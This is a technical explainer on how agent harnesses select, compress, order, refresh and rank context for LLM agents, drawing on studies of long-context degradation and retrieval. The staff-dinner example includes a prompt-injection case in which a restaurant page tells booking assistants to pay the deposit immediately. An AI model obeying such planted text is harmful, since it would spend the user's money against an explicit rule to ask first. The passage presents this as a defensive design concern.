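# Context governance for LLM agents: how agent systems choose, shorten, order, refresh and rank what the model sees

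## What the model sees at each step of an agent's work

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the text it receives for each call must include everything it needs to know about the task beyond what it learned in training. An LLM agent is a model that works on a task through many such calls and takes actions between them, such as running commands, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) gives a common short definition: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

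Before each call to the model, a program called the harness puts together the text the model will see. The text for a given step is called the working context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, describes the harness as the part that runs the loop, runs tools, reads and writes memory, and recovers from errors. Engineers often use "agent" loosely to mean the model and the harness together.

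Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers bill by the token. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its output. In 2024, windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million. Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that the hope that year was that developers would put everything into the window and let the model sort it out. The simplest harness works this way.

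### One step of the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains the loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine, using the example of a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt that contains the provider's system message, the tool definitions, general instructions for the model in use, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user keeps on file, the name of the current folder, and finally the request.

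The model can respond with a message, which returns control to the user, or with a request to run a tool. Here it requests the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, then calls the model again with the full first prompt, unchanged, followed by the model's reasoning (in encrypted form), the tool call, and the command's output. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

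A step is one round of reading, acting and getting a result back. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 real sessions with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code from 43 developers. A user's request took 8.8 model calls on average. A session can include many requests, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,100 steps.

After a few dozen steps the working context of a typical agent holds material of several kinds, by several hands:

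| Part of the working context | Who writes it | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The model's provider and the builder of the harness | Hardly at all |
| Tool definitions: each tool's name, purpose and parameters | The builder of the harness, the user, outside suppliers of tools | Hardly at all |
| User messages, including standing instructions such as "ask before deleting" | The user | Whenever the user writes |
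| Past actions: tool calls, messages, reasoning | The model | At every step |
| Tool observations: file contents, search results, test logs | Anyone whose text or program the tool reaches | At every step |
| Retrieved documents | The documents' authors | Whenever a search brings one in |
| Memory: notes from earlier steps or sessions | The agent or the harness | Whenever one of them loads a note |

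All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI's interface tags each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should carry. The model can still follow an instruction contained in a web page, despite these tags.

### The history and the visible context

In the README example the working context is the complete record of the work so far. Nothing requires this. Write $h_t$ for the full history before step $t$: the instructions, the user's messages, and every action and observation up to that point. Write $z_t$ for the working context, the text the model actually gets at step $t$. Some procedure $M$ turns one into the other under a token budget $B$, and the model $\pi$ picks its next action $a_t$ from the result:

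$$z_t = M(h_t; B), \qquad \kappa(z_t) \le B, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t)$$

Here $\kappa$ counts tokens, and $M$ is the context manager. The notation is adapted from *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The budget need not equal the model's context window. In that paper's experiments, the window was 128,000 tokens, and the manager started working at 64,000.

The two trivial choices of $M$ are to return all of $h_t$, which works as long as the history fits, and to discard the old history without replacing it. Su and colleagues use both as experimental controls. They use the term "context manager" only for methods between these two, such as keeping only the most recent part of the history or replacing old material with a summary.

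What would make one $z_t$ better than another? *AMBER* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents, proposes that the model should act on the shortened context roughly as it would have acted on the full one:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid z_t) \approx \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

This is a reasonable test for lost information, but nobody can run it once $h_t$ is too long for the context window. It also treats behaviour on the full history as the ideal, although models often do worse as their input gets longer.

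The formula also flatters many real systems, because it gives $M$ the entire history to work from at every step. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, use a second model to edit the agent's context after each step, and that editor receives only the previously edited context plus the newest action and observation $o_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = M(z_t, a_t, o_t)$$

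Under this rule, a detail that the editor deletes at step 12 is missing from step 13 onward unless the agent can fetch it again. For this reason, *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) distinguishes between what stays visible, what the system preserves exactly and what the agent can recover later. In the system it describes, a long item can leave the visible text while an archive keeps its exact contents under an identifier, and the agent can retrieve them later. MemGPT, an earlier system, also moved text between the context window and outside storage.

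The equations do not specify what controls $M$. *ECHO* (2026) allows for a fixed rule, such as a limit on length or number of turns, or for the agent itself to decide to tidy up its context.

### The arithmetic of keeping everything

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of fixed material (instructions, tool definitions, the request) and each step adds 2,000 tokens of actions and observations. If the harness keeps everything, step $t$ sends

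$$10{,}000 + 2{,}000\,(t-1)$$

tokens, so step 50 sends 108,000. The 50 calls together send

$$50 \times 10{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 2{,}950{,}000$$

tokens. Only 108,000 of those are distinct; on average the harness has sent each of them 27 times. Doubling the task to 100 steps raises the last call to 208,000 tokens and the total to 10.9 million, which is 3.7 times as much. The size of a single call grows linearly with the number of steps, and the total grows with its square.

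The assumed 2,000 tokens a step is close to real usage. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the steps that lengthened the context added an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The median step re-read about 119,000 tokens of earlier material and added 875 new ones. Agents outside programming show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On the navigation task of *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), where agents explore images to work out a location, the median input for Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth, and a median episode used 649,000. Across the benchmark's main evaluation, 93 episodes ended because the request grew too large for the provider to accept.

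Resending also makes agents more expensive than chatbots. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real software issues. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and input made up most of the cost. Total input grows quadratically when steps are of similar size and the full history is carried forward unchanged, as in their set-up, though they call the growth exponential.

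Limiting the size of each call caps the peak context, meaning the largest single prompt, but *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that it puts no bound on cumulative consumption over all calls. In the example above, if the harness drops old material so that no call exceeds 60,000 tokens, the peak falls by 44 percent, but the total falls by only 20 percent, to 2.35 million, and every further step still adds 60,000. That total assumes that the agent never needs what the harness dropped. If it does, it may search again or re-read files, and *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that each of those extra turns also resends the whole context. Providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have already processed it, yet Zhu and colleagues estimate that such re-read text still made up 59.5 percent of the cost of their sessions.

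The example agent fills a 128,000-token window at step 60 and a million-token window at step 496. Most sessions end well before filling the window. Zhu and colleagues detected compaction, the replacement of older history with something shorter, in 9.7 percent of the sessions they studied. Keeping everything is therefore a workable default for a harness on short tasks, and the hard limit matters mainly on long ones.

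### Five decisions

A hypothetical agent is booking a staff dinner. The office manager wants a room for 40 people on a Thursday in March, sets a budget of 2,000 euros, and tells the agent to ask before paying any deposit. The agent can search the web, read the office mailbox and fill in booking forms. By step 30, it has opened nine restaurants' pages, read a few dozen emails and received two quotes. The person or program that assembles its working context at step 31 has five decisions to make.

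- Retrieve. The mailbox holds thousands of messages, and a handful matter, among them last year's list of allergies. Something must pick them out, and must pick the moment to load them: at the start, or only when the agent comes to choose a menu.
- Compress. The nine pages take up 60,000 tokens, and the agent needs perhaps two lines from each. A summary frees the space. It can also lose the sentence about deposits, which the manager gave once, at step 1.
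- Order. The summary, the allergy list and the deposit rule can each stand near the beginning, the middle or the end. Position affects how well the model uses a passage, and changing early text makes the next call more expensive.
- Refresh. At step 6 one restaurant's page showed the room as free. The page is still in the working context at step 31, and the room has gone. At step 20 the manager raised the headcount to 46, so the context now contains both numbers.
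- Trust. One restaurant's page includes a line telling booking assistants to pay the deposit at once to hold the table. The page is a fair source on menus and prices. It has no authority over the office's money, and the working context has to make that difference plain to the model.

A choice on one of these can undo a choice on another. If the summary of the nine pages leaves out which page each statement came from, "pay the deposit at once" may reappear at step 31 as an ordinary part of the plan, with no sign that a restaurant wrote it. Opening every page again before booking would correct the out-of-date availability but add another 60,000 tokens.

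### Where the names come from

Programmers used to speak of prompt engineering, the craft of wording a request well. The term "context engineering" spread in June 2025, and accounts differ on who coined it. Manning's *Context Engineering*, a book for developers, credits a post of 19 June by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify. But Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, had credited Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, on 15 June, so Lütke's post popularised a phrase already in use. Cognition, quoted in Antonelli's *Context Engineering* (2025), said that prompt engineering meant writing the task in the ideal form for a chatbot, while context engineering meant "doing this automatically in a dynamic system". According to Willison (2025), the term changed because most people had come to understand "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing things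 into a chatbot.

In *Context Engineering 2.0*, Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the practice goes back to the "context-aware" computing of the 1990s, when devices adapted to a user's location or activity. The purpose is similar, but the methods have little in common, since those earlier systems combined sensor readings and triggered fixed rules.

"Context management" is the narrower term and the usual one in research papers. Yi and colleagues use it to mean controlling the working context within a single long task, as distinct from memory that lasts across tasks and users.

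"Context governance" is a more recent and less settled term. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, define it through six properties of a document store: it records who wrote each document and when, identifies every version, exposes tampering, returns the same documents for the same query, logs which versions informed each output, and can rebuild its state at any earlier checkpoint. Their motivating case is a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk threshold the organisation had replaced a year before. The search index held both versions and did not mark which was in force. The six properties match the features of the specification the paper introduces, so they are better read as a proposal than as an agreed definition. They also cover only outside documents, not the agent's own history. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends similar records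 inside the agent's loop. Each summary should record its source texts and the summariser's version, so that investigators can later reconstruct what the agent could have known at a given moment. In this wider sense, context governance concerns the same five decisions as context engineering, with more weight on written rules, provenance (the record of where each piece of text came from) and audit.

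## Why more context can produce worse answers

Most of the work behind the five decisions would be unnecessary if a model could take in everything and ignore what it did not need. The million-token windows of 2024 made this seem close, and Google marketed Gemini 1.5 Pro mainly on the size of its window. Breunig recalls this as the height of the "RAG is dead" moment. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and puts only the best matches into the prompt, and people thought a large enough window would remove the need to search. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million tokens, but it was hard to run and never caught on.

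Optimism about long contexts drew support from the "needle in a haystack" test, in which someone hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Models came to score almost perfectly, but the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so matching words is nearly enough to find it.

The agent booking a staff dinner has a harder job because, to find one restaurant's deposit terms at step 31, it must read past long menus, eight other restaurants' terms and two different headcounts. Adding text therefore lengthens the prompt and can also bring in passages that resemble the right one or contradict it. Researchers have tried to measure these effects separately.

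### Length by itself

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra length hurts even when the model can find everything it needs. They used problems that models solve well in short form: school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval), and adding three variables from a list of 50. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the gap with essays. To check that the model could still find the problem, they separately had it recite the problem word for word.

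With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2 percent.

The researchers then weakened the filler by replacing the essays with blank space. For the two open models, they also tested masking the filler completely. With the filler masked, the model uses only the evidence and the question to answer, and only the distance between them changes. The table gives accuracy in percent, without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

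| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked filler | Mistral 7B, masked filler | GPT-4o, blank space | Gemini 2.0, blank space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97 → 47 | 66 → 32 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GSM8K | 86 → 67 | 65 → 49 | 88 → 81 | 83 → 89 |
| MMLU | 63 → 42 | 54 → 42 | 82 → 81 | 82 → 78 |
| HumanEval | 57 → 7 | 35 → 27 | 68 → 65 | 86 → 84 |

Length alone badly hurt the small models but mostly did not hurt the large ones. Masking is a different test from blank space, though, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. The paper also reports that a Claude model's MMLU score fell from 82 to 15 percent. That figure is hard to rely on because two of the four rows of Claude results are identical, and the paper gives the model's version as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another.

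Accuracy fell even when masking left the model nothing extra to attend to. This doesn't fit the most common explanation of why long prompts hurt, which is that a model has to divide its attention across all the tokens it receives. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave that explanation in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, and said that trimming irrelevant tokens therefore always helps. Du and colleagues point to earlier work that attributes the drop to a positional bias from training. If that is right, better training on long texts should reduce the effect, which would be consistent with the smaller losses in the larger models.

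The same paper tests a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard test of answering questions from documents.

### Passages that resemble the right one

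Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) contains the best-known tests of misleading filler. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and varied the input length while keeping the task the same. The company sells a retrieval database, so it has an interest in the results, but it published the code.

Distractors, sentences on the same topic as the question that do not answer it, can lower a model's accuracy. In one experiment, Chroma hid a college classmate's best writing tip, which was to write every week, in texts of eight different lengths. Models had to find it with no distractor, one, or all four that Chroma had written, which included a professor's best tip and the classmate's worst. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. The newer Claude models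 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

The less the question's wording resembled the hidden sentence, the faster accuracy fell as the text grew. The better models answered the same questions correctly in short texts, so the questions themselves were not too hard. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order than when the essays kept their natural flow, a result that is still unexplained. An agent's history is usually closer to the unshuffled essays.

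Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about a user's past chats. The full chat histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and a trimmed version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better on the trimmed version. Claude Sonnet 4, asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. This is a best case for selection because the trimmed versions came from labels that marked where the answer was, which no context manager has.

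### Passages that contradict each other

Evidence that contradictions in the context can worsen answers comes from an experiment with conversations. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (Breunig, 2025) describes how a team from Microsoft and Salesforce took complete prompts from several benchmarks and gave models the same information spread over several messages. Scores fell by an average of 39 percent, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1.

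The models had started answering before they had all the facts, and their early wrong answers stayed in the conversation. The team thinks the models then relied too heavily on those answers. Length is an unlikely cause, since the conversations held only as much information as one ordinary prompt, plus the replies. But the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of contradiction, because a request that arrives in pieces may be harder for other reasons. Agents constantly produce similar material, such as abandoned plans and failed fixes. Facts that change during a task cause a related error, as when a model books for 40 people even though the new figure of 46 is also in its context.

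### Four types of failure in agents

Breunig sorts the failures into four types, by what a developer would see going wrong.

*Context poisoning* occurs when a false statement enters the context and later steps keep referring to it. The standard example comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue with a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. In the game, a guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, which does not exist in the original. The agent repeatedly set out to get the tea anyway, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

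Google's report traces the mistake to training rather than to the context. The model had picked up facts about the remakes during training. But the context could preserve such a mistake, because the harness stored a list of goals, replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. The report uses "context poisoning" for cases where goals and summaries fill up with misinformation, which can take a very long time to undo. It treats the tea as one example of a wider problem with fixations, while Breunig uses it in the 2026 talk as the example of poisoning.

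Zhang's harness used a second instance of Gemini as a reviewer, which critiqued the play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. Google reports that this reviewer was also a source of fixations. For the second run, the prompt told the model to act as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. That avoided several errors of this type, but may also have kept the agent from using some helpful knowledge. According to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*, the first run took over 813 hours and the second 406.5. Zhang had also adjusted the set-up between runs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new instruction alone.

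*Context distraction* means that the model relies too much on a long history and too little on what it learned in training. In the same game, when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This happened even though the model accepts over a million tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

*Context confusion* occurs when unnecessary material makes a model's response worse. In a test that Breunig cites, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on a query when the prompt described 46 tools, even though the descriptions fit easily in the context window, but succeeded when the prompt described 19.

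*Context clash* occurs when parts of the context conflict, as in the Microsoft and Salesforce conversations. Agents that use third-party tools also risk a clash, because the tools' descriptions can contradict the rest of the prompt.

These types overlap. In the passage on clash, Breunig attributes the result of the split prompts to "Context Confusion". The types work better as names for symptoms than as causes. For example, the repeated moves in Pokémon could come from the length of the context or from the many similar moves already in the history.

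### How much of the effect remains in 2026

Labs have since replaced most of the models in those tests. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer ones on eight kinds of task, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The table compares a model's score over lengths up to 128,000 tokens with its score over lengths up to a million.

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens | Relative loss |
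|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60% |

The average loss across all 26 models was 24 percent. The loss fell from 21 to 14 to 9 percent across OpenAI's successive versions, which is a large improvement, but on a single test. However, some of the loss reflects missing text, because the testers cut out the middle of any input that did not fit a model's window. Every loss also looks smaller than it otherwise would, because one of the three parts of the score comes from tasks whose length did not vary.

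The overall scores also hide big differences between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 98 on learning from labelled examples when the range extended to a million tokens, but its score fell from 85 to 50 on a retrieval test that has the model pick out one of several near-identical requests in a long conversation. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading commercial models had nearly reached the maximum score on simpler lookup tests, even at 512,000 tokens. These results suggest that frontier models can now find a distinctive fact almost anywhere in the context but still have trouble telling similar items apart. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) reports that how the facts are spread out also matters.

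Yen and colleagues designed their own tests of two other abilities. One is tracking a state through many changes, such as balls under cups that keep swapping places or files that go through a series of edits. On three of the six tasks that test this, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other commercial models often did no better than naive guessing at 512,000 tokens. Longer inputs contain more swaps, so the task itself also gets harder. The researchers also told the models not to rely on code, whereas a working agent could write a script or open the file.

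Tests of the other ability, learning a pattern from examples, give cleaner evidence about the effect of length. Seeing more of a chess player's past games should only help a model predict that player's next move. Some models improved at first as the input grew, then got worse. Across both abilities, the steepest drop between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens was about 80 percent. This range matters most for agents because a typical step in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected falls near its upper end.

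Long inputs hurt performance more when the task is also hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and makes them harder step by step. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the easy versions, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the difficulty rose. Some newer systems struggle at much shorter lengths. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model called Jev, which picks from a fixed set of outputs, scored 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent at around 20,000, although the longer inputs were different questions and may have been harder.

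### The case for leaving things in

A defender of the 2024 position can accept most of these results, since the losses are shrinking with each generation and many of the worst figures come from small or old models. Every removal also risks cutting a sentence the model needs, and a larger window cannot restore it. Du and colleagues ran into this problem with their copy-then-solve remedy. On the document test, the small open models failed to copy out the right evidence and then scored lower than with the full text, so the paper does not report the remedy's results for those models.

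The best evidence against keeping everything in context now concerns cost. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the harness shortens their context frequently. On software engineering tasks, performance did not collapse even when the model took at most one action per context. With leading open models, long contexts could cost up to seven times as much as short ones.

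Shortening the prompts neither raised the scores nor made them collapse, which suggests that long prompts did not seriously harm these models and that shortening did not often remove something vital. For the strongest models, lower cost is therefore a strong reason to cut an otherwise clean history, while accuracy alone is a weak one. Weaker models can gain more accuracy from shortening, but they are also worse at choosing what to keep.

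Poisoned and contradictory material is a separate problem that has little to do with the amount of context. A false goal such as "find the tea" takes only a few tokens and can misdirect an agent as easily in a short context as in a long one.

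## Retrieval: choosing what to bring in, and when

Retrieval loads material that the model cannot currently see, such as an old email in the office mailbox, into the working context. The harness's developer has to decide when to load it and how to search for it. The same choices apply to tools, instructions and the agent's own history.

### Before the run or during it

RAG usually searches once, before the first call to the model. This is fast, and the model has the retrieved material from the start. But the search is based only on the user's request. A request for "a room for 40 people on a Thursday in March" doesn't mention allergies, so the search would probably miss last year's allergy list.

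In just-in-time retrieval, the context holds references, such as file paths, links and saved queries, and the agent uses tools to load their contents when it needs them. Anthropic points out that the references themselves are informative. For example, an agent can tell without opening any files that test_utils.py probably has a different purpose in a folder of tests than among the core source files. Each thing the agent finds can also guide where it looks next. This is slower than loading the content in advance because every lookup takes another step, and an agent with poor tools or poor guidance can fill its context with the results of unproductive searches.

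Coding agents bring in some context at the start and some during the run. Claude Code first loads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds notes and instructions for the agent, into the context and leaves everything else on disk. During the run, the model uses glob to find files by name pattern and grep to find lines of text that match a pattern. These tools read the files as they are at that moment, so there is no index to fall out of date. Anthropic thinks this mix may be better suited to legal and financial work, where the content changes less.

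The timing also affects which search errors matter most. *CodeGrep* (2026), which describes a search model trained to serve coding agents, treats an irrelevant file as more costly than a missing one. The agent can often find a missing file with its own tools, while an irrelevant file takes up context and distracts the model. The paper therefore scores search results with a measure that favours precision $P$ (the share of returned files that are relevant) over recall $R$ (the share of relevant files that the search returned):

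$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

A search with 90 percent precision and 50 percent recall scores 0.78, while one with 50 percent precision and 90 percent recall scores 0.55. Weighting precision over recall makes sense only if the agent can search again. If the harness loads all the context beforehand and gives the model no search tool, the model can't retrieve a file that the first search missed.

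### Searching by meaning and searching by text

Most RAG systems search by embedding. A program cuts the documents into chunks, and an encoder model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, such that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores these in an index. When a query arrives, the encoder does the same to it, and the program returns the chunks whose lists $d$ lie closest to the query's list $q$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

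$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Embedding search helps when the agent doesn't know which words the code uses. In a typical example from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent is asked where a program handles authentication. Embedding search can find the file middleware/session.ts even though the word "authentication" never appears in it. An agent with only grep would have to think of trying "session" or "login". Grep works better when the agent knows the exact name. If it needs every use of PaymentFailedError, an embedding search may also return passages about other payment errors. Splitting files into chunks for embedding can also cut a function in half.

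Companies that have added embedding search to their agents report gains, mostly small ones. Cursor's agent answered questions about code 12.5 percent more accurately with both embedding search and grep than with grep alone, and improved most in projects of 1,000 files or more. In Cursor's test on live users, embedding search raised code retention by 2.6 percent in projects of that size, and switching it off led to 2.2 percent more dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to a talk page from the AI Engineer Europe conference. These averages include many requests that had little use for the search, according to the same page, so the effect on the others could be larger. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2 percent less time, with no change in quality.

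Academic comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 questions about 15 Python projects. In one set-up, the agent searched an embedding index. In the other, a planning agent delegated the search to a sub-agent with its own working context. The sub-agent explored with text search and returned a condensed result. The agents with the index answered 65.2 percent of the questions correctly, and the delegating agents 46.2 percent. A correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 with delegation.

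The experiment changed two things at once, so its result isn't decisive against text search. The largest group of failures in the delegating design, 41.8 percent, came from the hand-off between planner and sub-agent, and in 91 percent of those cases the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. These 414 failures are 14.4 percent of all the delegating agents' runs. Even if all of them had been correct, the design would have reached only about 60.6 percent, so the hand-off probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the gap, with 89.3 percent against 39.7, while the other three models differed by 6 to 11 points. The projects also didn't change during the test, which is the best condition for an index. In a project that changes many times a day, the index has to keep up, and a wrong answer from an outdated index is hard to notice.

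*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking on a different task, answering 116 questions about long chat histories. The researchers tested ten pairings of a model with a harness; the harnesses included Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and their own, Chronos. When search results went straight into the context, text search beat embedding search in all ten pairings. The researchers suggest that the answers were often exact dates, counts or phrases, which text search finds precisely, while embedding search also brings in passages on the same topic that don't answer the question. Chroma's experiments with distractors suggest that such passages would probably make the model's answers worse.

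However, the ranking was not very consistent within the paper. When the harness saved results to a file that the agent then had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten pairings, and the accuracy of Codex with GPT-5.4 using text search fell from 93.1 to 55.2 percent. A second experiment tested how irrelevant chats affect accuracy. Its full-history condition should match the first experiment. The table compares the two, in percent correct.

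| Model and harness | Text search, experiment 1 | Embeddings, experiment 1 | Text search, experiment 2 | Embeddings, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2 | 44.0 | 81.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 89.7 |

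The winner changed in three of these five pairings, and one score moved by 27 points. The paper does not explain the differences. Chronos also started every run with 15 results from embedding search, so its text-search condition did not test text search alone. The results are better evidence for the paper's more modest claim, that the harness matters about as much as the search method, than for a general preference for grep.

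*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) best explains why both camps can be right. It tests how well each method ranks a project's files when the query describes a code change. For text search it uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The main measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right files are near the top of the first ten results.

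On carefully written problem statements, embedding search scored 0.121 higher than BM25 when both searched chunks of 1,000 characters. That size suits encoders, which cut off long inputs, but not BM25. When BM25 searched whole files, the gap shrank to 0.034. The remaining gap came mostly from queries that lacked the rare names used in the code. To supply such names, the researchers had a language model add likely function, file and error names to each query without seeing the code. This raised BM25's score from 0.498 to 0.613, above embedding search's original 0.532. The same additions helped embedding search much less.

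A coding agent does something like this whenever it makes up search terms for grep. Xue and colleagues tested agents on 96 tasks. The share of runs in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04 between search tools. On a set of 30 tasks, that share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the model.

Small models are worse at guessing names, and embedding search helps them more. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small trained models found the right files more accurately with embedding search than with grep at every stage of training, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to finish in about two searches. On one benchmark, though, the same model identified the exact class or function better when it used grep.

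Where an index is practical, there is little reason to choose. Reciprocal rank fusion merges the two result lists by giving each document $d$ the score

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_i(d)}$$

where $\text{rank}_i(d)$ is its place in list $i$ and $k$ is a constant, often 60. In Xue and colleagues' development set the merged list scored 0.609, against 0.550 for embeddings and 0.507 for BM25. They also built about 30 programs to predict which method would win on a given query, and even the best of them did not detectably beat always merging.

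### Loading tools and skills when needed

Tool definitions also normally stay in the prompt from an agent's first step to its last. They can do harm even when they fit in the context window, as in Breunig's example of the model that failed with 46 tools but succeeded with 19. Anthropic's 2025 guide lists bloated tool sets among the most common failures the company sees. The guide argues that if a human engineer can't say which of two tools to use in a situation, the model won't do better.

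The remedy is again just-in-time retrieval. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how Claude Code now defers some of its tools, keeping their full definitions out of the context until the agent looks them up with another tool, ToolSearch. Skills are similar. Each is a guide to one kind of job, kept in its own file or files, which the agent opens when that job comes up. Anthropic moved detailed instructions on reviewing and verifying code, which most steps did not need, from Claude Code's system prompt into skills.

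Together with other cuts, this shrank the system prompt by more than 80 percent for advanced models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic measured no drop in its coding tests, but it gives no scores. Part of the reduction came from deleting rules altogether, including some that conflicted with one another. Anthropic's own transcripts showed the same request containing both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. Newer models usually worked out what the user wanted, but they had to reason through the conflict first.

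Deferred loading, like ordinary document search, only works if the agent realises that it lacks something. If the dinner agent doesn't know there is a tool for checking the office calendar, it may ask the manager for free dates or guess. For a few tools that the agent uses constantly, keeping the definitions in context is simpler and saves a step.

### Trials of instruction files

CLAUDE.md and its equivalent for other agents, AGENTS.md, are the main files coding agents still load in advance. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file. It typically contains an overview of the code, build and test commands, and the team's conventions. Many harnesses can write one automatically.

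Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran four agents, each a harness paired with a model, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones whose developers had written a file. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file and with a model-generated one, and attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' file as well.

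Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Cost rose more clearly, by 20 and 23 percent on the two sets with generated files and by up to 19 percent with developers' files.

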